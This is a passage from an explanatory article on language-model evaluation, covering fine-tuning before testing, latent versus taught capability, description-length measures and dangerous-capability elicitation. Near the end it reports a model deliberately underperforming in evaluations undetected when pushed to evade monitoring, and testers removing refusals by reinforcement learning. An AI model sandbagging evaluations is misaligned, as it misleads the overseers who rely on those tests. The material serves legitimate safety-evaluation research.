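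A tester can measure several of these within one long prompt. Suppose a model has to decode ten messages written in the same invented cipher and sees the correct answer after each attempt. Averaged over many ciphers, model A decodes 60 per cent of first messages and 66 per cent of tenth messages, while model B goes from 40 to 70 per cent. A starts with the better score, but B improves more. The tester has to shuffle the messages, since the later ones might otherwise be easier. To measure retention, the tester can insert an unrelated task and then return to the cipher. To measure whether the earlier learning transfers, the tester can add a second cipher with a related rule. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have a similar structure, because each level builds on the rules of earlier ones.

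In another design, the tester puts new material in the prompt, such as the grammar of an invented language, and asks questions that depend on it. The tester should also ask the questions without the material. If a model scores 15 per cent without the grammar and 60 per cent with it, the material accounts for 45 points, and the other 15 come from pre-training or guessing. A low score with the grammar is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn the grammar or may have trouble with any long document.

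If systems that start well also learn fast, a fixed test would be enough to identify fast learners. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the answer depends on whether learning is measured in points gained or in the share of errors eliminated. On the medical benchmark, Wang and Heckel's method raised Gemma-3-1B from 21.9 to 42.3 per cent and MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4 to 86 per cent. The weaker model gained more points (20.4 against 16.6), but the stronger one eliminated a larger share of its errors (54 per cent against 26 per cent). In the 2024 study, the older models gained more than the newer ones because they had more left to learn about the format. A large gain may therefore reflect poor preparation rather than fast learning, and gain scores are also statistically unreliable.

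### Does the ranking depend on the budget?

Because learning curves can cross, train-before-test ranks models only for the amount of training the tester chose. In the 2024 study, older models without fine-tuning started to beat guessing on MMLU only at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion parameters). After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M (410 million parameters). Fine-tuning could therefore have let a tester rank the smaller models, most of which would have shown no difference without it.

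The benchmarks in the later study had between 1,000 and 50,000 training examples each, and the rankings still agreed fairly well, so the order cannot have been very sensitive to the budget within that range. This is little evidence of how models would rank for a developer with 50 examples, or for one who plans weeks of reinforcement learning. The safest approach would be to score models at several budgets and publish the curve, but that would multiply an already large amount of computation. Fine-tuning the 56 models in the 2024 study took about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with about 400 for testing them.

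Training settings are part of the budget too. A learning rate that suits one model may harm another, so the older models might have caught up only because the settings favoured them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on MMLU by choosing the best of five learning rates for each newer model and leaving the older models' rates unchanged. The newer models' estimated lead rose from −0.5 to 0.5 points and was still not significant.

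### Closed models

Outsiders often cannot fine-tune commercial models, because the companies keep the parameters private and some make it hard for customers to train the models. Zhang and colleagues accept this limitation but blame the companies, and hope the procedure will give companies a reason to open their models to fine-tuning. Until then, the procedure leaves out many of the models that people most want to compare. The reinforcement-learning version has the same problem, since it also changes the parameters.

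Examples in the prompt partly substitute for fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues put five solved questions in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a little over a third of the improvement they got from fine-tuning. Five examples can show a model the format, but they give it far less practice than thousands of training questions. A longer prompt might achieve more, and testers can use one with any model that accepts it.

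### Does agreement mean that the tests measure potential?

Rankings can agree perfectly without measuring potential. If a tester ignored the answers and ranked models by parameter count, every benchmark would give the same order and τ would be 1. Agreement shows that the rankings reflect something stable, which could be size, potential or a shared flaw in the tests.

The choice of benchmarks may have raised the agreement as well. Zhang and colleagues left out five on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, failed to improve after fine-tuning. Models that still score near chance rank in a more or less random order, so including these benchmarks would probably have lowered the average agreement. Most of the 24 that remained are multiple-choice tests, and differences in how well models learn that format could produce some agreement on their own.

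Their best reply is that base models rank in a similar order after fine-tuning as they did by perplexity beforehand, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have created the ranking. The similarity is some evidence for this, but perplexity also improves with size and computation, so it doesn't show whether the ranking reflects potential or scale.

A ranking by potential should predict which models do best when developers adapt them in some other way. Zhang and colleagues' results partly meet this standard. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, and models that did well after one kind of training tended to do well after another. That is useful to anyone planning to fine-tune a model on a few thousand labelled questions. For longer tasks, such as writing software over several hours, researchers would have to rank models by train-before-test, train them for those tasks, and check whether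 the order holds among models of the same size.

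## What successful fine-tuning shows about the earlier model

Training every model on the task before scoring it makes comparisons fairer, but it does not show where the models' abilities came from. When a model fails a task but succeeds after training on a few hundred examples, people often conclude that it had the ability before the training.

1. The model failed the task before fine-tuning.
2. After fine-tuning on a small dataset, it succeeded on new cases.
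3. So small a dataset could not have supplied the ability.
4. The ability was therefore latent in the earlier model.

A model that succeeds after fine-tuning often had part of the ability already, because fine-tuning usually builds on something from pre-training. But success alone does not show which part. The evidence is better when the model learns faster than a comparison model that lacked the relevant pre-training, or when it succeeds on cases that the fine-tuning data could not have taught.

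The earlier model may also have failed only because it answered in the wrong format, like the model that wrote "Paris" instead of "B". In that case, the argument's conclusion that the ability was latent is correct, but fine-tuning was not needed to show it.

### How much a small dataset can supply

A small dataset can contain everything a model needs for a task, particularly if the task is to recall facts. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of their Llama 3 model. One was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. They fine-tuned the model on one direct question about each event and its answer, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 8 to 65 per cent. This shows only that the model memorized many of the answers. They also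 asked follow-up questions that were not in the training data, such as who the singer's father is, and accuracy on these rose from 12 to 37 per cent. For a version they had first trained to answer in steps, it rose from 27 to 55 per cent.

A model that correctly answers "Billy Ray Cyrus" has combined a fact about the song, which it learned from the new data, with the name of the singer's father, which it almost certainly learned in pre-training. Its success therefore involves both teaching and elicitation.

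Even a few demonstrations can teach a model a new skill. Three worked examples of an unfamiliar card game might reveal all its rules. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning is not automatically elicitation, because good demonstrations may teach behaviour the model would not have produced by itself. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much they teach, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring this in bits.

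### Shortcuts and wrappers

A model can also succeed by using a different ability from the one the tester has in mind. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied this with small models whose pre-training was completely controlled. In the main experiment, the models learned during pre-training to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. Most of the practice was usually with the letter a, and b made up 0.1, 10 or 30 per cent, depending on the model.

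The team then fine-tuned each model to count only b's. They planted a shortcut in some or all of the fine-tuning examples by using strings with exactly one more b than a, so a model could answer correctly by counting the a's and adding one.

Models that had hardly practised on b generally relied on the shortcut, so they did well on strings where it worked and badly on the rest. Models with more practice learned to count b's properly, even when most (but not all) of the fine-tuning examples allowed the shortcut. If every test string had contained the extra b, both kinds of model would have passed. Testers therefore need to include cases where likely shortcuts fail.

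Jain and colleagues also tried removing neurons (the network's individual computing units) from models that used the shortcut. If a model had been fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made it count a's again and do worse at the fine-tuned task. A simple linear formula could also recover the number of a's from the model's intermediate calculations. The model was still counting a's, and fine-tuning had added a small component, which the team calls a "wrapper", that changed the result.

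Further training quickly undid the wrapper. The team trained models that had stopped counting a's to count them again. Those with plenty of early practice on b recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps, and those with very little took about 3,000. A comparison model previously trained to count b's needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

The models were very small, the tasks were artificial, and fine-tuning did not always leave the old ability intact. In a related experiment, a learning rate ten times higher changed the underlying computation when the data contained no shortcut. The work still shows how the argument for latent capability can go wrong. The models that used the shortcut did succeed because of a latent ability, but it was the ability to count a different letter.

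### A comparison model without the relevant pre-training

The most direct test of whether the dataset could have supplied the ability is to give the same data to a model that lacks the relevant pre-training. The crudest version uses an untrained network. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried many ways of adapting the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their best score was 67.6 per cent with the pre-trained model and 1.1 per cent with random initial parameters. Pre-training was essential, but the untrained network had not learned English either, so the comparison does not show that pre-training supplied any mathematics. A better control would be a model pre-trained on the same text with the mathematics removed.

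Jain and colleagues ran a control of this kind with models that write simple children's stories. They pre-trained some models on data that included stories with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They pre-trained a control model on data without twists. They then trained all of the models to write twists and used a classifier to estimate how many of their stories had a twist. The table compares the control with two models that started from the same level and differed in learning rate.

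| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists in pre-training, first model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists in pre-training, second model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pre-training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had seen twists in pre-training learned faster, but a test run only after 3,000 steps would have found no advantage for them. The experiment's percentages are rough, since almost all are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories. The loss is clearer evidence, because in the models that had seen twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the comparison models never reached.

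### Facts that the model half knew

Nobody controls the earlier state of an ordinary language model so closely, but testers can sometimes measure it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this for the codes that biomedical databases assign to terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. These codes make a good test because a model can hardly work them out by reasoning.

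Before fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked it for each code 50 times, sampling its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigned. They counted a code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. To score the model's accuracy, they instead always took the most probable next token.

They first trained the model on 800 terms from a database of human symptoms and traits. It knew 22 of the codes at the start and had learned 71.9 per cent after 20 passes through the data. It learned 98.4 per cent of the terms for which it had latent knowledge, after 2.9 passes on average, and 69.7 per cent of the rest, after an average of 11.4. The difference in speed remained after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appeared in the biomedical literature and in expert annotations. At any point in training, the model was on average 2.72 times as likely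 to learn a code it did not yet know if it had latent knowledge of it (hazard ratio 2.72, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.98 to 3.73).

By the end of training, a code with latent knowledge was only about 1.4 times as likely to have been learned as a code without it. Success on a fact in the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model had latent knowledge of it beforehand, and the speed of learning is more informative. The test for latent knowledge can also miss weak traces, so some of the codes that seemed completely new may not have been. If the model gives the right code 1 per cent of the time, all 50 samples will be wrong in about 60 per cent of cases.

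The other experiment tested codes that were not in the training data. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi took 800 terms from a database about genes, trained the model on half and withheld the rest. The model already got 21 of the withheld codes right before this training. Of the other 379, it got 22 right (5.8 per cent) after at least one of the 20 passes. These successes were concentrated among the roughly 40 terms with latent knowledge, and the model almost never got a withheld code right without it. The hazard ratio for latent knowledge was 13.67, with a wide confidence interval (4.39 to 42.59) because there were so few successes. Codes that were common in biomedical articles were also more likely to become correct, with a hazard ratio of 3.39.

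Here the argument for latent capability is much stronger, because the training data did not contain the answers. Fine-tuning seems to have made a few weak memories strong enough to become the model's most probable answer. The lasting benefit may be smaller than 5.8 per cent, because that figure includes any code the model got right after one pass but wrong after a later one.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

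In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment (here, training the model to be a helpful assistant) teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. The researchers took 750 of these from online forums and how-to articles and wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and equal to or better than those of an earlier OpenAI model trained on human feedback in 65 per cent. They also tended to prefer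 its answers to those of a copy of LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

These results are impressive for 1,000 examples, but they measure people's preferences, which are a poor test of a claim about capabilities. Raghavendra and colleagues used tasks with right answers instead. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The first scored 14.7 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark and the second scored 46.5 per cent. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to the same problems, and preferred the first model's 84.4 per cent of the time and the second's 0.24 per cent of the time. It favoured the first model's helpful style even though that model got fewer answers right.

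They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number rose to 1,000 and then to the full training set of 7,500. Accuracy on the tasks they studied followed a power law, with each doubling of the examples multiplying the score by about the same factor. This fitted their data well, though it cannot continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar division in a 1-billion-parameter model: a little fine-tuning on form was enough, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning, though whether it created new ability is a separate question.

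The results are strong evidence that a few examples are not enough to bring a model to its best performance. They are weaker evidence that the later examples taught it something new, because a weak latent ability may also need a lot of training to become reliable. Even the half-known codes took nearly three passes on average.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of the training from the rest by adapting only a model's final layer. This was nearly enough to make the model safe and polite, but it raised the score on school mathematics by only 10.3 points, to 14 per cent, well below the fully trained model's score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and they see no reason why latent knowledge should be in a form that a linear layer can extract.

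They propose a more exact version of the hypothesis. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

C(T, δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to the parameters θ.

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, and standard software libraries do not count towards its length. The hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest need only a short program with a pre-trained model, but would need a very long one without it.

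On GSM8K, the pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to raise the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent. A program that small could not contain a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4 per cent. The smaller SmolLM3 reached its best score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all its parameters.

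Shorter programs may exist, because the true minimum is uncomputable and researchers can report only the shortest they have found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. But their results help reconcile the two sides. After pre-training, a model can need very little further information to reach a good score on a difficult task, while the last few points may require far more. The original hypothesis is therefore plausible as a claim about reaching a good score, but too strong as a claim about all of fine-tuning.

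### When fine-tuning fails

When fine-tuning fails to produce an ability, that shows the earlier model lacked it only if the same training would have worked on a model that had it. Poor data, unsuitable settings or too little training can each cause fine-tuning to fail even when the model has the ability.

The LIMA examples show how the choice of training data can distort an estimate of what a model could learn. A tester who used only those 1,000 examples would have estimated Llama 3's ability in school mathematics at 14.7 per cent, although a different 1,000 could raise it to 46.5 per cent. The quality of the examples matters as well as their relevance. When Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller LLaMA on 2,000 unfiltered forum answers, its replies scored half a point lower for helpfulness, on a six-point scale, than when they trained it on 2,000 carefully chosen ones.

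The learning rate can be too low or too high. In the counting experiment, models with very little practice on b learned to count it only if the learning rate was high enough. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to teach recent events to Llama 3 Instruct, which had learned to refuse questions about anything after its training data ended. Their attempts to overcome the refusals, such as raising the learning rate, made the model's behaviour worse in other ways.

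The model in the experiment on biomedical codes was still learning new codes when training stopped after 20 passes. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi cite earlier work suggesting that up to 100 passes may produce nearly complete learning. Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge a model already has. The model knew 43 gene codes at the start and got 24 of them wrong after at least one pass. The risk was about ten times lower for the codes in the training data.

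Failure is more informative when the tester has checked that the training works on abilities the model is known to have. The 800 symptom codes provide such a check. After 20 passes, the model had failed to learn 1.6 per cent of the codes for which it had latent knowledge and 30.3 per cent of the others. Failure was therefore about 19 times as likely when the model lacked latent knowledge of a code, which makes it much stronger evidence that the knowledge was absent than success was that it was present. But the averages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 codes, so the 1.6 per cent probably represents a single code. The ratio also applies only to this model, data and training method.

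### Estimating the most a model could do

AI developers rely on fine-tuning to find out how dangerous a model could become. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) hid abilities in language models and concluded that testers should use fine-tuning, where possible, to recover them.

The question is most pressing for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computation, but not enough to train such a model from scratch.

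The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. This cut its refusal rate almost to zero and had little effect on its general abilities. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another on 264 cybersecurity puzzles.

Scores in biology rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of questions, the released version had scored zero only because it refused, so much of its later success there came from eliciting abilities it already had. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, however, and browsing rarely helped with them. Further training raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

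The fine-tuned models generally scored below o3, a model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In outside biology tests, they scored about the same as o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field.

For a decision about release, the score that matters is the highest one that any method within an attacker's budget could produce. It hardly matters whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it, because an attacker could do the same training. Testers can try only some of the methods available to an attacker, so their best result is a lower bound on that highest score, apart from measurement error. Testing can therefore show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

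Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and left out some skills, their tools were basic, and they did no further pre-training, which an attacker might use to restore hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They had some evidence that restoring the documents would achieve little, because o4-mini scored about the same and its biology data had not been reduced in the same way. An attacker could also make repeated attempts. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them.

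A company that releases a model on this evidence judges that the model's true maximum is not much higher than the best score it found. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for this judgement in cybersecurity, where none of the other methods it tried added more than four points. But the judgement can become outdated, because the parameters remain available while fine-tuning methods improve.

For closed models, developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, while the fully trained model refused to take part. Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes another such test. Removing refusals can reveal latent capability, but the score is weak evidence of what an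 attacker could add through fine-tuning unless the developer also trains the model for the dangerous task, as Wallace and colleagues did.

A model might also score below its ability without refusing. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*), Anthropic says it had another model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. The sample included tests of a helpful-only version. Such checks may not be enough for newer models. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

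## Measuring how much fine-tuning had to supply

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring what fine-tuning supplies in bits instead of examples. The measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates how much generalizable information a model takes in from its fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments, models took in far less information when they already had the relevant skill than when they had to learn it. But EDL also depends on the training settings, and no particular number of bits separates eliciting an ability from teaching one.

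The quantity matters for safety because anyone with a handful of examples could bring out an ability that needs only a few bits.

### Loss as the length of a code

A sender can use a model's predictions to compress a message by giving short codes to the outcomes to which the model assigns high probability. With the best possible code, an outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3. This code length equals the model's loss, apart from the base of the logarithm.

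Donoway and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a message from Alice to Bob. Both have copies of the same model and the same list of questions, and they have agreed on every training setting. Only Alice has the correct answers (the labels).

1. Both copies of the model predict the answer to the first question.
2. Alice sends the correct answer in a code based on that prediction.
3. Bob decodes it, and both of them train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical.
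4. They do the same for each remaining question.

By the end Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters. The message length is the total number of bits used to encode the labels. Each label was encoded before the model trained on it, so memorizing it afterwards cannot shorten the message. The statistician Philip Dawid developed this approach in 1984 and called it "prequential", short for predictive sequential.

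### Excess description length

Part of the message is of no use for later questions. If a coin toss decides each answer, every label costs 1 bit however long the model trains. EDL therefore subtracts what the same number of new labels would cost with the finished model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th label the first time that label appears, n is the number of labels, and L is the finished model's average loss per label on a separate test set. Further passes through the data can lower L, but they add nothing to the sum in brackets.

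Suppose a developer fine-tunes one model on 4 labels, which take 3.0, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4 bits to encode, and another on 1,000 labels, which take an average of 1.5 bits each. Both finish with a test loss of 0.3 bits.

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the training labels | 4.8 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Cost of as many new labels afterwards | 1.2 bits | 300 bits |
| EDL | 3.6 bits | 1,200 bits |

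The two models end up equally good, but the second took in about 333 times as much information in total. The EDL per label is fairly similar (0.9 bits for the first model and 1.2 for the second).

A low EDL indicates elicitation only if performance also rose. A model that already does the task well has little left to learn, so its EDL will be low. EDL will also be low if the labels are random or the learning rate is so small that training changes nothing. In the last case, the loss might stay at 3.0 bits per label throughout training, and the EDL would be zero even if the model had a large latent ability.

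Testers should also check accuracy separately, because EDL is calculated from probabilities. Suppose a model ranks the right answer first on every question, and fine-tuning raises the probability of that answer from 40 to 90 per cent. Its loss falls from 1.32 to 0.15 bits, but if it always gives its most probable answer, its accuracy was already perfect before fine-tuning.

### Probes, control tasks and surplus description length

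Researchers who study the inside of networks had faced a similar problem. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network may represent the property, or the probe may have learned it from its own training examples.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to tell these apart. They gave each word a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. A network cannot already represent these random labels, so the probe can predict them only by memorizing. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

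A year later, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov judged probes by description length instead of accuracy. Two probes may both reach 95 per cent accuracy, but the one that needs many more examples to get there uses more bits to encode the labels along the way. Description length therefore reflects the effort of learning, which a final accuracy score leaves out.

EDL is closely based on surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021. They subtracted from the total description length n times the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach. If that loss were 0.1 bits per label in the four-label example, the surplus would be 4.8 − 0.4, or 4.4 bits. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so Donoway and colleagues use the finished model's test loss instead. EDL is therefore easy to calculate from ordinary training records, but a poor training run can lower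 it.

### What the theorems establish

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero or more on average if the examples are independent draws and each training step, on average, does not raise the loss on new cases. Training can break the second condition if the learning rate is too high or the model starts to memorize. A clearly negative EDL is therefore a sign that fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting new cases.

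Another theorem is that the expected EDL per label equals the average loss during the first pass minus the final loss. Under the same conditions, the average loss during training cannot exceed the starting loss, so EDL per label is a lower bound on the total improvement. The paper instead describes EDL as an upper bound on the improvement from training. In the four-label example, EDL per label is 0.9 bits, while the loss fell by 2.7 bits, from 3.0 to 0.3.

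A third result connects EDL with surplus description length. If training approaches the best possible loss as the data increase, the difference between the two measures, divided by the number of labels, approaches zero. The total difference may still grow. With 10,000 labels and a finished model that is 0.01 bits per label worse than the best possible, the two measures differ by 100 bits. Donoway and colleagues do not claim to know how fast the per-label difference shrinks for neural networks.

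None of these theorems implies that a low EDL identifies a latent ability. The case for that claim comes from experiments and from simplified examples that Donoway and colleagues call conceptual illustrations.

### Four simplified learners

Random labels provide the baseline for EDL. Suppose 1,000 questions have four options each, and the correct option is chosen at random. A model that gives every option a probability of 1/4 uses 2 bits to encode each label, or 2,000 in total. The labels contain nothing that helps with new questions, so the model's final loss is also 2 bits and its EDL is zero. The proof assumes that the model keeps giving the options equal probability. A real model may memorize the labels and become overconfident. If its loss on new questions rose to 2.5 bits while the total stayed at 2,000, its EDL would be −500.

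In another illustration, a learner is considering eight equally likely rules, only one of which gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so if that is the correct label, encoding it takes 3 bits. The label also rules out the other seven rules, so every later prediction is correct. A pre-trained model may be in a similar position when given "What is 2 + 2?", because the text could continue with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of answer the task calls for.

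However, a label's average information about the rule cannot exceed the uncertainty in the label itself, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can. A "no" would have provided only 0.19 bits and left seven of the eight rules. Weighted by their probabilities, the two answers provide 0.54 bits on average, and a yes-or-no label can never average more than 1. The benefit can still be much larger than the information in the label, since a 3-bit label may improve the answers to thousands of later questions.

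The model of teaching is a task that requires many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are 100 facts, each question depends on one of them at random, and seeing one example of a fact saves 4 bits whenever it comes up again. For K facts that each save Δ bits, the expected EDL after n examples is approximately

KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)],

which gives the following figures.

| Examples | Facts seen | EDL | EDL per example |
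|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 100 | 63 | 106 bits | 1.06 bits |
| 179 | 83 | 214 bits | 1.19 bits |
| 500 | 99 | 384 bits | 0.77 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 bits | 0.40 bits |

EDL per example rises at first because a model trained on only ten facts can rarely use them. In the elicitation example, EDL per example falls from the start. If the four bit counts are typical of new questions, training on one label gives an EDL of 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 bits. The EDL per label drops to 1.6 bits with two labels and 0.9 with all four.

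The paper therefore proposes a rise in EDL per example as the sign of teaching. But EDL per example eventually falls with both teaching and elicitation, so a tester who started with 500 examples would see only the fall and might mistake teaching for elicitation. The paper also describes growth as fastest near the point where the model has seen every fact, which takes about 519 examples on average here, but its formula puts the peak in EDL per example much earlier, at 179 examples.

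Learning a format can produce the same mistake. Suppose a model has to answer in the form "The answer is X". The unfamiliar wording takes 6 bits to encode in the first answer and none afterwards, while X takes 4 bits every time because the model has not begun to learn the task. The EDL is 10 − 4 = 6 bits with one example and 46 − 40 = 6 bits with ten, so the EDL per example falls from 6 bits to 0.6. This fall looks like elicitation, although the model has learned only the wording. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer itself, which gives an EDL of zero here. A tester could also teach the format beforehand.

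### The pattern in language models

Donoway and colleagues outline experiments with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and the 1-billion-parameter TinyStories-1B. As predicted, EDL per token on arithmetic and reasoning tasks fell steadily with more data when the ability was latent, and rose at first when the model had to learn it. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped almost to zero, as it should if it measures learning that carries over to new cases.

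*Bits That Count* (2026) reports different patterns for elicitation and teaching across several families of models, on tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation required orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large fraction of its best performance.

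In the most convincing experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a related task. A task that had shown the teaching pattern now showed the elicitation pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the experimenters had taught the skill, they knew it was there without inferring it from EDL. Multiplication is clearly defined and easy to test, though, and the patterns may be less distinct for an ability such as planning a long project.

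They also measured how much a model could learn through a limited number of adjustable parameters. If the number is small enough, LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning. This happened when EDL exceeded about 1 bit per adjustable parameter in teaching tasks, and at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation tasks. With a million adjustable parameters, LoRA would therefore start to do worse at roughly a million bits for teaching and 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation.

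Lack of storage does not seem to explain why the elicitation threshold is lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. That is close to the teaching threshold and 20 to 200 times the elicitation threshold, though the comparison is rough because they measured the knowledge in whole models rather than what fine-tuning adds. Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open. Until someone finds one, the thresholds are useful for predicting when LoRA will do badly, but they are weak evidence of whether an ability was latent.

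### How few parameters are enough

Researchers can also limit what fine-tuning supplies by letting it change very few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained only a randomly chosen subset of parameters. The experiments measured how much of the gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one this training closed. If the pre-trained model scores 40 per cent and full fine-tuning raises that to 80, a score of 60 closes half the gap.

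Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to 50 per cent of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted the relationship, which held across subjects, question formats, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of plain text. These counts are upper bounds on how many parameters a model needs, because better training might achieve the same with fewer.

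Reinforcement learning can require even less. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a version of LoRA that can shrink to a single adjustable parameter. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91 per cent accuracy on GSM8K by adjusting 13 parameters. On harder tests, including the AIME competition, they kept 90 per cent of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

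These results support a stronger argument for earlier ability than the one from a small dataset.

1. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, so training can have supplied at most 208 bits through them.
2. Solving varied mathematics problems in words requires far more information than that.
3. The trained model solved 91 per cent of the problems.
4. Most of what it used was therefore in the model before this training.

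By comparison, 208 bits can store only 26 letters of ordinary text. The argument assumes that nobody built mathematical knowledge into the fixed parts of the method. It does not show that the ability was fully latent, because 13 numbers had to change and the right prompt might not have been enough. It might be better to say that the earlier model was very close to having the full ability.

The reverse argument, that a model lacked an ability if fine-tuning needed many parameters to produce it, is much weaker, because the ability may be latent and another method may need fewer. Morris and colleagues found that, starting from the same model, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to reach the same performance, so the difference must come from the training method. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions trains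 the model to copy their wording and layout as well as to reach the right answer.

Training settings can have a similar effect. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-Tuning* reports that training a random selection of a model's parameters matched LoRA on various tasks with fewer trainable parameters, but required a larger learning rate than expected. A tester who kept the usual learning rate might have concluded that training so few parameters was not enough.

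### The same model can have different EDLs

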